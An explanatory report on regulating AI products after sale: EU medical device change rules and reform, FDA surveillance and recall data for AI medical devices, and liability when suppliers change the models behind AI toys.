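EU medical device law has no explicit counterpart to the FDA's change plans. A company that wants to retrain the AI in a certified device generally has to ask its notified body about each new version. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding change plans, which Canada and Japan already accept. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR) requires much more monitoring after sale than toy law does.

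### Which changes need approval first?

The MDR groups devices by rising risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs a diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so a notified body has to assess the manufacturer before sale. In class I, the manufacturer usually assesses its own device and decides on changes alone.

The clearest rule on changes applies to class III devices and most class IIb implants, because the notified body examines each of their technical files. The manufacturer needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety and performance or its conditions of use. The notified body decides whether to supplement the existing certificate or carry out a new conformity assessment.

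For devices in the middle risk classes, the notified body certifies the manufacturer's quality system and checks the technical files of only a sample of devices. The manufacturer must report plans for substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices it covers, but the MDR doesn't define "substantial". Each notified body instead agrees with its manufacturers on procedures for reporting and assessing changes to a device's design, intended purpose or claims.

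Two companies with similar software may therefore have different duties if their contracts are with different notified bodies. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) acknowledges that notified bodies don't apply the rules consistently enough. Under most such contracts, a company that retrains a fracture detector would probably need approval, since retraining is meant to change the device's performance. It could correct a spelling mistake in a menu without approval and just record the change.

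The MDR handles version numbers better than toy law does. Every device has a unique identifier, and software needs a new one if a change to its algorithm affects its performance, safety or interpretation of data. A minor bug fix changes only the part of the identifier that shows the version. A hospital can therefore find out which version analysed an X-ray.

### How does MDCG 2020-3 sort software changes?

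The most detailed EU guidance on software changes comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of national authorities chaired by the Commission. The group wrote it for devices certified before the MDR. Manufacturers can keep selling these devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class, if they make no significant change to the design or intended purpose. After a significant change, the device needs full MDR certification before the manufacturer can sell more of it.

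In the guidance, called MDCG 2020-3, MDCG (2023) uses a main flowchart and four more specific ones, including one for software. These are typical results:

| Significant | Not significant |
|---|---|
| A new clinical function, such as detecting a second disease | A security patch that adds no function |
| A major change to an algorithm that affects clinical results | A bug fix, if the bug posed no safety risk |

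Retraining is likely to count as a significant change if it alters the results a doctor sees, even if the new results are better. A company with an old certificate therefore has a reason to keep its current model until it is ready for full certification.

OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2020-3*, a consultancy's explanation of the guidance, correctly says that companies whose devices all have MDR certificates can legally ignore the guidance. But its criteria are used more widely. The MDCG based its guidance for in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests, on the same document, and SQS's *MDCG 2020-3*, from a Swiss certification body, traces the flowcharts to an older guide on which design changes manufacturers should report. A company with an MDR certificate still faces almost the same question, and its notified body can use the flowcharts or set a different threshold.

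### What must a manufacturer do after the sale?

The manufacturer of any medical device must have a post-market surveillance plan. The plan sets out how the company will collect data on devices in use, and which indicators and thresholds will make it reconsider whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. It also covers clinical follow-up, in which the company gathers more evidence from patients, for example through a register or a new study. A company that considers follow-up unnecessary must justify leaving it out.

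For devices in class IIa and above, the manufacturer summarises the results in a periodic safety update report. It must update the report at least once a year for classes IIb and III and every two years for class IIa. The report covers sales, the balance of benefits and risks, the main findings of clinical follow-up, and an estimate of how many people use the device.

A bad update might not show up in these reports if the company doesn't separate its results by software version. Suppose it releases a new version of its fracture detector every quarter, and each version reads the same number of X-rays. If three versions find 92% of fractures and the fourth finds 80%, the yearly average is 89%, which may not look alarming.

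Serious incidents have fixed deadlines, counted from when the manufacturer learns of the incident. The Commission wants to extend one of them:

| Incident | Deadline now | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Serious threat to public health | 2 days | 2 days |
| Death or unexpected serious deterioration in health | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 30 days |

An incident counts as serious if it led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. The MDR therefore covers some near misses that the rules for toys and speakers leave out. If a faulty detector misses a broken neck but a radiologist notices the fracture in time, the manufacturer may still have to report the error.

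But an incident normally involves a malfunction or a decline in performance. A detector that finds 92% of fractures will miss 8 in 100 even when it works as promised, so a single miss is weak evidence of a fault. The MDR's duty to report trends is more useful here, because it requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents, or in expected side effects, if the rise could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks.

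The manufacturer chooses the method and the threshold. Suppose it normally receives 20 complaints a month about minor missed fractures and investigates if it receives 30 or more. If complaints arrive independently, random variation alone would trigger an investigation about once every four years. If a bad update raised the average to 30, the company would have a roughly even chance of noticing in the first month. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner, but it would also cause more false alarms.

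A manufacturer that fixes a medical device to prevent serious incidents must report the fix to the authorities, in advance unless the matter is urgent, and send users a safety notice. It can't make the fix quietly, as a speaker company might by replacing the model on its server. The same rules would apply to a software rollback made for this reason.

Medical devices are exempt from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and their manufacturers don't have to report a cyberattack that poses no risk to patients or public health. The European Commission calls this "an important cybersecurity gap" and proposes that manufacturers report such attacks too.

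### How do these duties fit with the AI Act?

In June 2025, the MDCG (2025) published MDCG 2025-6, a document of questions and answers on devices that come under both the MDR and the AI Act. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that most AI devices that need a notified body are also high-risk under the AI Act, although this doesn't change their class under the MDR. A class I device that the manufacturer assesses alone is generally not high-risk.

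The manufacturer can add the AI Act's requirements to its existing quality system, technical file and surveillance plan, provided that it meets both that act and medical device law in full. One notified body can assess the device under both. The manufacturer has to make a separate report under the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination.

The two laws are less consistent when the software changes. MDCG 2025-6 covers predetermined changes, according to Al-Faruque (2025) in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act*. The AI Act exempts planned changes from a new assessment, but the MDR has no equivalent exemption, so a planned retraining could still need the notified body's approval under the MDR.

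A notified body could probably reduce this problem by approving a series of planned versions together, since the MDR already requires these bodies to assess planned changes. But a cautious notified body can refuse, and the manufacturer has no clear legal basis for insisting.

### What would the Commission's reform change?

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed that notified bodies divide changes into three groups: changes a manufacturer can make without telling the notified body, changes it must report but can make without approval, and changes that need approval first. Where appropriate, the notified body and the manufacturer would also agree on a predetermined change control plan. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the Commission included these plans partly to make it easier to change AI software.

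In the United States, one regulator authorises every change plan. In the EU, each plan would go to one of 51 notified bodies (the number designated under the MDR when the Commission made its proposal). Most are private companies paid by the manufacturers they assess. One body might accept a 2-point fall in sensitivity where another accepts none. The Commission wants to supervise notified bodies more closely, which would help, but common minimum criteria for AI updates would deal with the problem more directly.

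The benefits may also take time to arrive. Baker McKenzie (2025) points out that notified bodies would first have to rewrite their procedures, and often their contracts, so companies might have to ask for the looser treatment themselves.

Other parts of the reform would reduce outside checks. Certificates now last at most five years, and the Commission would replace this limit with periodic reviews based on the device's risk. A detector retrained every quarter goes through 20 versions in five years, and renewal lets the notified body compare the latest version with the one it first assessed. The periodic reviews could include the same comparison. The Commission also wants less frequent safety reports and lower risk classes for some software.

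The Commission estimates that the whole reform would save more than €3 billion a year. It didn't carry out an impact assessment, arguing that its simplification measures had no viable alternatives. This is hard to accept for change control, where the American system is an obvious alternative. The Commission did invite comments and received 427 valid submissions, 260 of them from companies or business associations and one from a consumer organisation.

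### Should the AI Act apply to devices in full?

The most disputed part of the proposal would exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act. Annex I of the act lists product laws in two sections. AI in products covered by Section A must meet the act's high-risk requirements directly, while those requirements reach Section B products only through their sector's own rules. The Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B.

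MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* supports the move. The trade association gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer, whose manufacturer already has to prove clinical validity and monitor safety under the MDR. It argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without protecting patients any better. However, the AI Act doesn't require a separate procedure, and MDCG 2025-6 lets manufacturers combine its requirements with the MDR's, which weakens the objection. Some duplication surely remains, but less than the example suggests.

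Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposes the move. The campaign group warns that AI devices would still be called high-risk but would no longer have meaningful high-risk duties, and it doesn't think copying the requirements into device law would close the gap. The proposal's wording supports this concern. The Commission "may" set AI requirements for devices and would have to consider the AI Act when using certain powers, but it would have no deadline for using them.

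The European Parliament backed the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, during negotiations on a separate law amending the AI Act, Medical Device Network reported. But in those negotiations, Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on 7 May to keep medical devices in Section A, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*.

### How far has the reform got?

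The rest of the reform is still going through the legislature. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026. EU health ministers adopted the Council's position on 8 December, according to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, so manufacturers can't yet rely on the new change plans.

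Industry broadly supports the reform. MedTech Europe (2026) welcomes certificates without a fixed expiry date and a clearer line between changes that need approval and those that don't. In its statement *MDR-Reform*, the German industry association Pharma Deutschland welcomes some of the Council's changes but criticises the decision to keep a recertification requirement.

TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* criticises the same position from the other side, warning that fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements could create safety gaps. This suggests that May's agreement hasn't ended the argument about AI. The association represents German testing companies, which sell independent checks and so have a financial interest in keeping them. Even so, it proposes a sensible alternative, in which only manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety would get fewer checks and lower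 costs.

### What do Britain, Canada and Japan allow?

| | Can a company agree changes in advance? | What happens when it makes a planned change? |
|---|---|---|
| EU now | No explicit procedure | The notified body usually assesses it |
| EU under the proposal | Yes, with its notified body, where appropriate | The company follows the agreed plan |
| Great Britain | Planned | The ordinary rules apply for now |
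| Canada | Yes, for devices that use machine learning | The company doesn't need to amend its licence |
| Japan | Yes, for many kinds of device | The company notifies the authorities instead of seeking a new approval |

Japan created its procedure by amending its device law in 2019, three years before the US Congress passed section 515C. The regulator reviews and confirms a company's change plan, and the company then only has to give notice when it makes a planned improvement. The procedure isn't limited to AI and can also cover hardware changes. Japanese companies have a firm legal basis for such plans, while companies in the EU don't.

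Health Canada's 2025 guidance on machine learning devices allows a company to submit a change plan with its licence application. Once Health Canada has authorised the plan, the company can make the listed changes without applying for the licence amendment that each significant change would otherwise require. As in the United States, the plan must stay within the device's intended use.

Great Britain gives companies more freedom than the EU to change medical device software because its regulations date from 2002 and follow older EU directives. Those directives put much diagnostic software in the lowest risk class, so its manufacturer can assess and change it without asking an outside body. In 2022 the government said it intended to introduce change plans and put riskier software in higher classes.

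The UK government told Parliament that the Commission's proposal would broadly bring EU law closer to current policy in Great Britain. EU device rules already apply in Northern Ireland. Great Britain accepts many devices certified in the EU, so a hospital in Leeds may have to wait for an EU notified body to approve an update before receiving it.

The FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator, the MHRA, published five joint principles for change plans in October 2023. Under these principles, a plan should be limited to specific changes, reflect the level of risk, rest on evidence, be transparent to users, and cover the device's whole life. The principles aren't binding and set no minimum scores, so two regulators could follow them and still disagree about the same update. They also don't create mutual recognition, so a company with an FDA-authorised plan for its fracture detector still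 needs Health Canada's agreement before using it in Canada.

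## How well does existing surveillance detect faults in AI medical devices?

For decades, American manufacturers have had to report deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, so these devices are a good test of whether surveillance after sale works for learned behaviour. The reports include some wrong answers from AI devices, but almost nothing about models that slowly get worse or work badly for one group of patients, because the reporting rules weren't written for such problems.

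### How a problem reaches the FDA

The FDA collects reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must send certain reports, and doctors and patients can send their own. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, or five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions.

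A reportable event can result from poor design, poor labelling or a user's mistake, as well as from a broken part (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*).

### Why a wrong output may never become a report

Suppose the fracture detector from the earlier example clears an X-ray of a broken wrist, the doctor agrees, and the patient goes home. Five things have to happen before this error appears in MAUDE:

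- someone finds the fracture later;
- someone checks what the software concluded;
- that person regards the error as a possible malfunction;
- the hospital tells the manufacturer;
- the manufacturer decides that the error meets the legal threshold.

If each step happened half the time, a rate chosen only for illustration, about 3 in 100 such errors would reach the database. By contrast, an infusion pump that stops working gets through the first three steps almost automatically.

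The third step is the hardest for learned behaviour, because even a good detector misses some fractures. Babic and colleagues describe a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient is healthy, the estimate may still be right, since it left a 20% chance of that. A fault would become visible only across many patients, for example if the device gave 100 of them the same 80% chance and only 30 were ill.

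Doctors may also stop using a device that gives poor advice. They have little reason to report the problem, and the manufacturer may never learn why they stopped.

### What the reports contain

Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices, all cleared as equivalent to older devices, with 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 594 (63%) of the reports. One is a laboratory instrument from bioMérieux that identifies microbes, and most of its 319 reports describe misidentifications. The other is DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, with 275 reports, mainly about incorrect readings.

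The study reports an even higher concentration, with fewer than five devices accounting for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. This is hard to reconcile with the study's breakdown by product type, in which the four most-reported types account for 776 reports, or 82%, but the reports are highly concentrated by either measure.

These two products are not necessarily the worst, because their manufacturers may be more conscientious about reporting, as Babic and colleagues point out. Their faults may also be reported more often because users can check the answers, for example by repeating a glucose test. Checking an X-ray reading is harder, and radiology accounts for 78% of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA has cleared, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

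The categories in MAUDE are also unreliable. MAUDE classes two of the 943 reports as deaths, both involving the glucose monitor, but neither report attributes the death to the device. In another case, a HeartFlow heart analysis was wrongly negative, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. MAUDE records this as an injury, although HeartFlow investigated and blamed one of its analysts, not the software.

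Many reports on AI devices lack basic details. The date of the event is missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% of reports on all devices, and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 13%. The location is missing from every report on AI devices and from 90% of reports on all devices. These gaps matter more for AI than for a hip implant. Without a date, an investigator may be unable to tell which version of the model was running, and without a location, a fault that affects only one hospital's scanners is hard to spot.

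MAUDE also doesn't record how often people use each device. Forty reports from a million scans would be much less worrying than twenty from a thousand. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, therefore treats such reports as evidence that AI devices can be involved in harm, but not of how often this happens. It cites a study of 266 reports, of which 16% described actual harm and only 4% described near misses. The near-miss figure may be low because people rarely report an error they caught in time.

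### Two studies of recalls

In the United States, a medical device recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, or the removal of a product. Two recent studies counted recalls of AI devices.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Recalls counted up to | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Time from authorisation to recall | 79 of 182 recall events came within a year | Median of 458 days |
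| Most common problems | Wrong diagnoses or measurements (109 of 182 events) | Use of the device (12 devices), software (11), output (10) |

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counted each pairing of a recall and a device as one event, so the 60 devices produced 182 events. A few often-recalled devices could strongly affect the results. Of the recalls, 43% happened in the first year, about double the rate that earlier research found for all devices cleared by the same route. Companies had not resolved 108 of the recalls when the study ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

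Lee and colleagues sorted the causes that manufacturers gave into five groups, one of which was changes made after the device went on sale. The other four groups add up to 180 of the 182 events, which leaves only two for such changes. Updates may rarely cause serious trouble, or the study may have missed cases where they did. A manufacturer whose update made a device less accurate might well describe the problem as a diagnostic error. The study also left out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, so it would miss a bad model that a company quietly fixed.

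*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also searched MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries for signs of trouble with the recalled devices. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither source, and only 14 had a MAUDE report. Some manufacturers may have found the fault through their own tests, which would be a success for surveillance. Even so, a regulator that relied on MAUDE alone would have had no warning of faults in two-thirds of these devices.

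Neither study isolates faults in learned behaviour. Many AI devices, such as scanners, are machines with a model inside. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined hardware and software but only 2.1% of stand-alone software. Hardware faults, such as a bad cable, could explain some of that difference. The international code for software problems covers both ordinary programs and AI systems, so it doesn't isolate faults in learned behaviour either.

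The evidence that better testing before sale prevents recalls is uneven. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren and colleagues found a weaker link. They estimated that the recall rate was 1.39 times as high for devices whose records didn't show whether a clinical study existed, but the range of 0.84 to 3.52 is compatible with no link.

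Evidence about particular groups of patients is even scarcer. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 13 of the same 43 recalled devices had a published clinical performance study. Only one of those studies gave results by sex, and two by age. If a device later worked badly for older women, most hospitals would have no original figure to compare its performance with.

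### Who notices drift?

MAUDE has no category for drift. Babic and colleagues explain that a change in a hospital's patients isn't an "adverse event", even if it makes the model less accurate. The number of drift reports in the database therefore can't show how common drift is.

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* points out that nobody has defined who should detect a decline in a device's performance or when a decline should trigger an update. The paper also suggests that many AI products are too new to have declined badly. It cites a finding that only 2% of the FDA's authorised AI devices had reported an update with new data. The 2026 review cites a finding that 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received new software versions. The two figures are compatible because a company can release a new version without retraining the model.

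In a well-known case of drift, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an AI tool in April 2020 that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pandemic had changed which patients were in the hospital, and the tool was raising too many false alarms. The tool was part of the hospital's records software and not an FDA-cleared device, but the case shows how drift can be discovered. Staff could easily notice the extra alarms, but if the tool had started missing sepsis cases instead, the hospital might have taken much longer to find out.

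Hospitals can look for less obvious failures by comparing a model's outputs with later diagnoses, but many lack the staff and data to do this.

### What the FDA has done since September 2025

The FDA asked for help with this problem on 30 September 2025 (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). In its *Request For Public Comment*, the agency acknowledged that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly with old data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. It asked which performance measures people use, what triggers a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls. It particularly wanted to hear about methods already working at scale with real patients.

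The American Hospital Association wanted the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices, fit any new requirements into existing rules, and deal with hospitals' lack of resources, the trade magazine 24x7 reported. The Association for Pathology Informatics (2025) supported oversight throughout a device's life. Professional associations for radiologists, family doctors and medical data specialists also responded.

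Neither the request nor the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI was a draft of new rules. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the discussion paper's ideas for monitoring. Companies could repeat benchmark tests at intervals, have clinicians review samples of a device's answers, and watch for declining performance. The FDA also asked how manufacturers should detect changes that a supplier makes to a rented model, a problem shared by toymakers that use such models.

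More controversially, the FDA asked whether it could accept greater uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This could bring useful devices to patients sooner, but only if the monitoring works, and MAUDE's record is not encouraging. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has been reluctant to do this in practice, although its guidance already allows it. Lenz also identifies a gap in the FDA's quality rules, which require new checks when a device's design changes but not when its performance drifts without a design change. The FDA may need new legal powers to close this gap.

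The FDA has started to pay for practical work. In September 2026, it awarded Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a way for several language models to grade AI-written radiology reports, using a million examinations (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). If the grades prove reliable, checking large samples of a device's answers would become much cheaper. The FDA has also made AI a priority for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

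On 3 December, the patient safety non-profit ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. When its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the plan two weeks earlier, he gave no timetable or budget, and ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help build the method (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). ECRI opened its own problem reporting network to AI errors in August and has begun to receive reports. The network may catch cases that don't meet the FDA's threshold, but it still depends on someone noticing the error.

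### Would better enforcement be enough?

Regulators could reasonably enforce the existing rules before adding new ones. Those rules already cover wrong outputs that could seriously injure someone, and the hundreds of reports about misidentified microbes show that manufacturers can report such errors. The FDA could pursue missing dates and locations without a new law, because these are failures to fill in a form. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for only 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for comparable devices without AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly designed rules for generative AI could delay patients' access to useful devices.

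However, the low rates are weak evidence of safety, because they would also be low if the database missed most errors. Regulators first developed the system for hardware such as stents and hip implants, and Babic and colleagues conclude that it is insufficient for AI.

Suppose every hospital followed the current rules, and the fracture detector's sensitivity fell from 92% to 80%. Among 1,000 patients with broken wrists, it would miss 200 fractures instead of 80. Many of the extra 120 patients would have a painful week but no serious injury, so the hospitals wouldn't have to report those cases. The manufacturer might receive a few more reports, but to recognise the decline, it would also need to know how many broken wrists the detector had examined.

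Enforcement would therefore make MAUDE better at recording individual failures, but someone would still have to measure performance across many patients. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers update the FDA every three months if the training data or conditions of use have changed significantly, and check for unequal results between similar patients. If all 1,357 cleared devices needed an update every quarter, the FDA would receive 5,428 a year, nearly six times the 943 reports they found over 14 years. Starting with the riskiest devices, as the hospital association suggests, would make that workload more manageable.

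Hospitals also need to plan what to do when monitoring finds a problem. Schabacker advises them to decide, before introducing a device, who has the authority to take it out of use. Otherwise, a hospital could discover that its fracture detector had become unreliable and keep using it while staff worked out who was allowed to switch it off.

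## Who is responsible when the manufacturer or its model supplier changes the behaviour?

A talking toy bear may depend on half a dozen companies, several of which can change what it says after it is sold. Under EU product safety law, the manufacturer of the finished toy is responsible to the authorities for all of them. Liability law determines who pays if a child is hurt, and the EU has recently rewritten its liability rules to account for software.

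### The companies behind a talking bear

Suppose a toymaker in Singapore designs the bear and sells it under its own brand. The toymaker buys a ready-made voice service from a software platform, which rents a language model from a developer and runs on a cloud host's servers. An importer in Rotterdam brings the bears into the EU, and parents buy them on an online marketplace.

| Company | What it contributes | How could it change a bear already in a home? |
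|---|---|---|
| Toymaker | The toy and its brand | New firmware, or a different platform |
| Software platform | Speech recognition, system prompt, content filter | A new prompt, filter or model |
| Model developer | The language model | A new version, or withdrawal of the old one |
| Cloud host | Servers | It normally can't, though an outage would silence the bear |
| Importer | Supply to the EU | It can't |
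| Marketplace | The sale | It can't, but it knows who bought the bear |

The toymaker in this chain has no contract with the model developer. If the developer announces a new version, the notice goes to the platform, and the toymaker learns of it only if the platform passes it on.

The marketplace is often the only company that can reach every buyer. In November 2026, more than 155 child safety organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to withdraw certain AI toys, notify existing customers and offer refunds. Pendley supports contacting buyers directly because both companies hold electronic purchase records.

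### What can the toymaker control?

The toymaker can insist that the platform use a dated version of the model, so that the developer can't replace it unannounced. This works only until the developer withdraws that version. If the developer offers each version for 18 months and a child keeps the bear for ten years, the toymaker will have to replace the model at least six times, each time by a date that the developer sets.

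The notice period determines whether the toymaker has time to test the replacement model properly. An automated test with 2,000 questions might take a day, but if the new model fails, the toymaker has to adjust the system prompt or the filter and run the test again. Ninety days' notice should normally be enough for several rounds, but not if a notified body also has to approve the change and takes four months. The contract should therefore require notice at least as long as the slowest approval, and a period in which both versions are available, so that the toymaker can put the same questions to each.

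Contracts have limits, however. A notice clause is little help if the supplier closes the toymaker's account for breaking its rules, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. A small company that signs up online also usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

The toymaker can protect itself better through the bear's design. It can run its own content filter, which stays in place whichever model generates the replies, and it can store some recorded stories in the bear for days when no tested model is available. It could also run an open-weight model on its own server, since nobody can withdraw a model it has already downloaded. But it would then have to find and repair the model's faults itself, which a company with no AI engineers may be unable to do.

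Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that companies that adapt someone else's model may lack the access or information to find the risks they create, while the original developer can't foresee every adaptation. They focus mainly on companies that make a safe model more dangerous, and they exclude those that use a model without modifying it. But their point about information applies at least as strongly when a supplier swaps the model, because the toymaker has to find out what changed without having made the change itself.

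### What must suppliers tell the toymaker?

The AI Act helps most if the bear counts as high-risk AI, which can't happen before August 2028. Under Article 25(3), the toymaker is then the provider of the AI if the AI is sold with the toy under the toymaker's name, or if the toymaker adds it under its own name after the sale. The toymaker has the provider's duties even if it wrote none of the software.

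Under Article 25(4), a company that supplies a component, tool or service for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider, here the toymaker, on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. For the bear, a useful agreement would cover the exact model version, its known weaknesses with children, the notice period for changes and access to new versions for testing.

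Article 25(2) separately requires the original provider of an AI system to cooperate when another company turns the system into a high-risk one, unless the provider has clearly ruled out such a change. CERRE points out that Article 25(4) has no such exception, so it is unclear whether a supplier that has prohibited high-risk uses still has to help a customer that ignores the prohibition. Such a duty would be odd, because a customer could then demand help with a use it had promised to avoid. A toymaker can avoid this problem by not building toys on a model whose developer forbids products for children.

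CERRE also finds that the Act contains little on how companies in the chain should notify each other of changes. A developer with very many customers may not know that one of them makes toys. If the bear isn't high-risk, the toymaker has no rights under Article 25 and depends mostly on its contract. The Act does require developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, but documentation of a model's abilities won't show how the model answers a five-year-old.

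### An approved update that harms another system

Better information sharing between companies would also help in CERRE's example of a hospital with four AI systems, each from a different vendor. An approved update to a risk score (System A) makes a ward alarm (System C) less reliable. System B uses the risk score when it suggests anaesthetic doses, and System D uses the alarm's results to help allocate beds.

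The update makes System A more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose it used to class 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and now classes only 150. The other 50 get looser alarm settings, although their condition hasn't changed. The new classification may be more accurate, but System C's provider chose the alarm settings to suit the old one. System C could miss a patient who is getting worse, and System D could then move that patient out of intensive care too early.

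None of the four providers has clearly broken a rule. System A's provider made an approved improvement, and System C's provider changed nothing. CERRE raises the question of how to divide responsibility in such cases but does not answer it.

A sensible division of responsibility would follow what each party knows. System A's provider knows that the scores will change, so it should warn its customers before the update. System C's provider knows which version of the scores it used in testing, so it should state that version. Only the hospital knows that it has connected the two systems, so it should hold back the update until someone has tested them together. The same division would work for a bear whose filter and model come from different companies.

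### What does the new Product Liability Directive cover?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

The new directive lists software as a product, whether a company sells it alone or inside something else. It also covers a "related service", a digital service without which the product can't perform one of its functions. A language model on a server fits this description, because the toy bear can't hold a conversation without it. Such a service counts as a component, so its supplier can be liable alongside the toymaker. The directive excludes only free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and a toymaker that builds such software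 into a bear is still liable for the bear.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it first supplied the product. The most important change for updates is that it loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a related service or a substantial modification within its control. Control includes changes that the manufacturer makes or agrees to, and also the mere ability to supply updates. A toymaker whose platform uses a model's general name rather than a specific version has arguably agreed to every new version in advance. Even if it hasn't, it can still update the bear, so it would struggle to argue that it had lost control.

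The defence also fails if the defect is a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. If a consumer group shows that the bear's model gives dangerous advice and the toymaker does nothing, the toymaker can't defend itself by proving that the bear met every standard when it left the factory. But a bear isn't defective just because a better model has come out.

A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A toymaker therefore can't blame someone else for what the bear learned from a child. The court must also consider the foreseeable effect of other connected products, which would matter for the hospital's alarm system.

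The directive covers only some kinds of harm:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for work.

A family couldn't use the directive to reclaim the price of the bear. If a bear talked to a child about sex, as Kumma did with researchers, the family could claim only if the child suffered a medically recognised psychological injury. A leak of recordings of the child wouldn't count as destruction or corruption of data, so the family would have to rely on data protection law.

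The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the company placed the product on the market. If a toy bear is sold in 2027, a claim over a swap of its AI model in 2036 could expire in 2037. The ten years start again only if the swap is a substantial modification and someone makes the modified bear available. Compensation claims too could therefore depend on whether an update "supplies" a toy again, which is unsettled.

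### How many EU countries have adopted the new rules?

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*, but by 4 December the Austrian government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament. At least four countries, and probably a few more, were therefore ready, but many were going to be late.

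A directive can't create duties for a private company by itself. In a country that hasn't passed a new law, an injured family would normally have to sue under the old one, although judges must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national laws also differ. Manufacturers can generally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. According to Covington (2025), whose survey runs to August 2026, Germany and at least eight other countries have kept this defence, while Finland's draft omits it. The German draft also allows compensation for non-material harm such as pain and suffering.

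### Is AI software a product in American law?

American product liability law varies by state, but liability has often depended on a product's condition when it left the manufacturer. Pendley observes that a toymaker that updates its toys may keep control of them for years after the sale, so their original condition is a poor guide to who caused a defect.

American courts also traditionally treated software as a service, which isn't subject to strict product liability (liability without proof of carelessness). McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) see a shift away from this view in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that its app was software rather than a tangible good, but a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the claim on 21 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's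 *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

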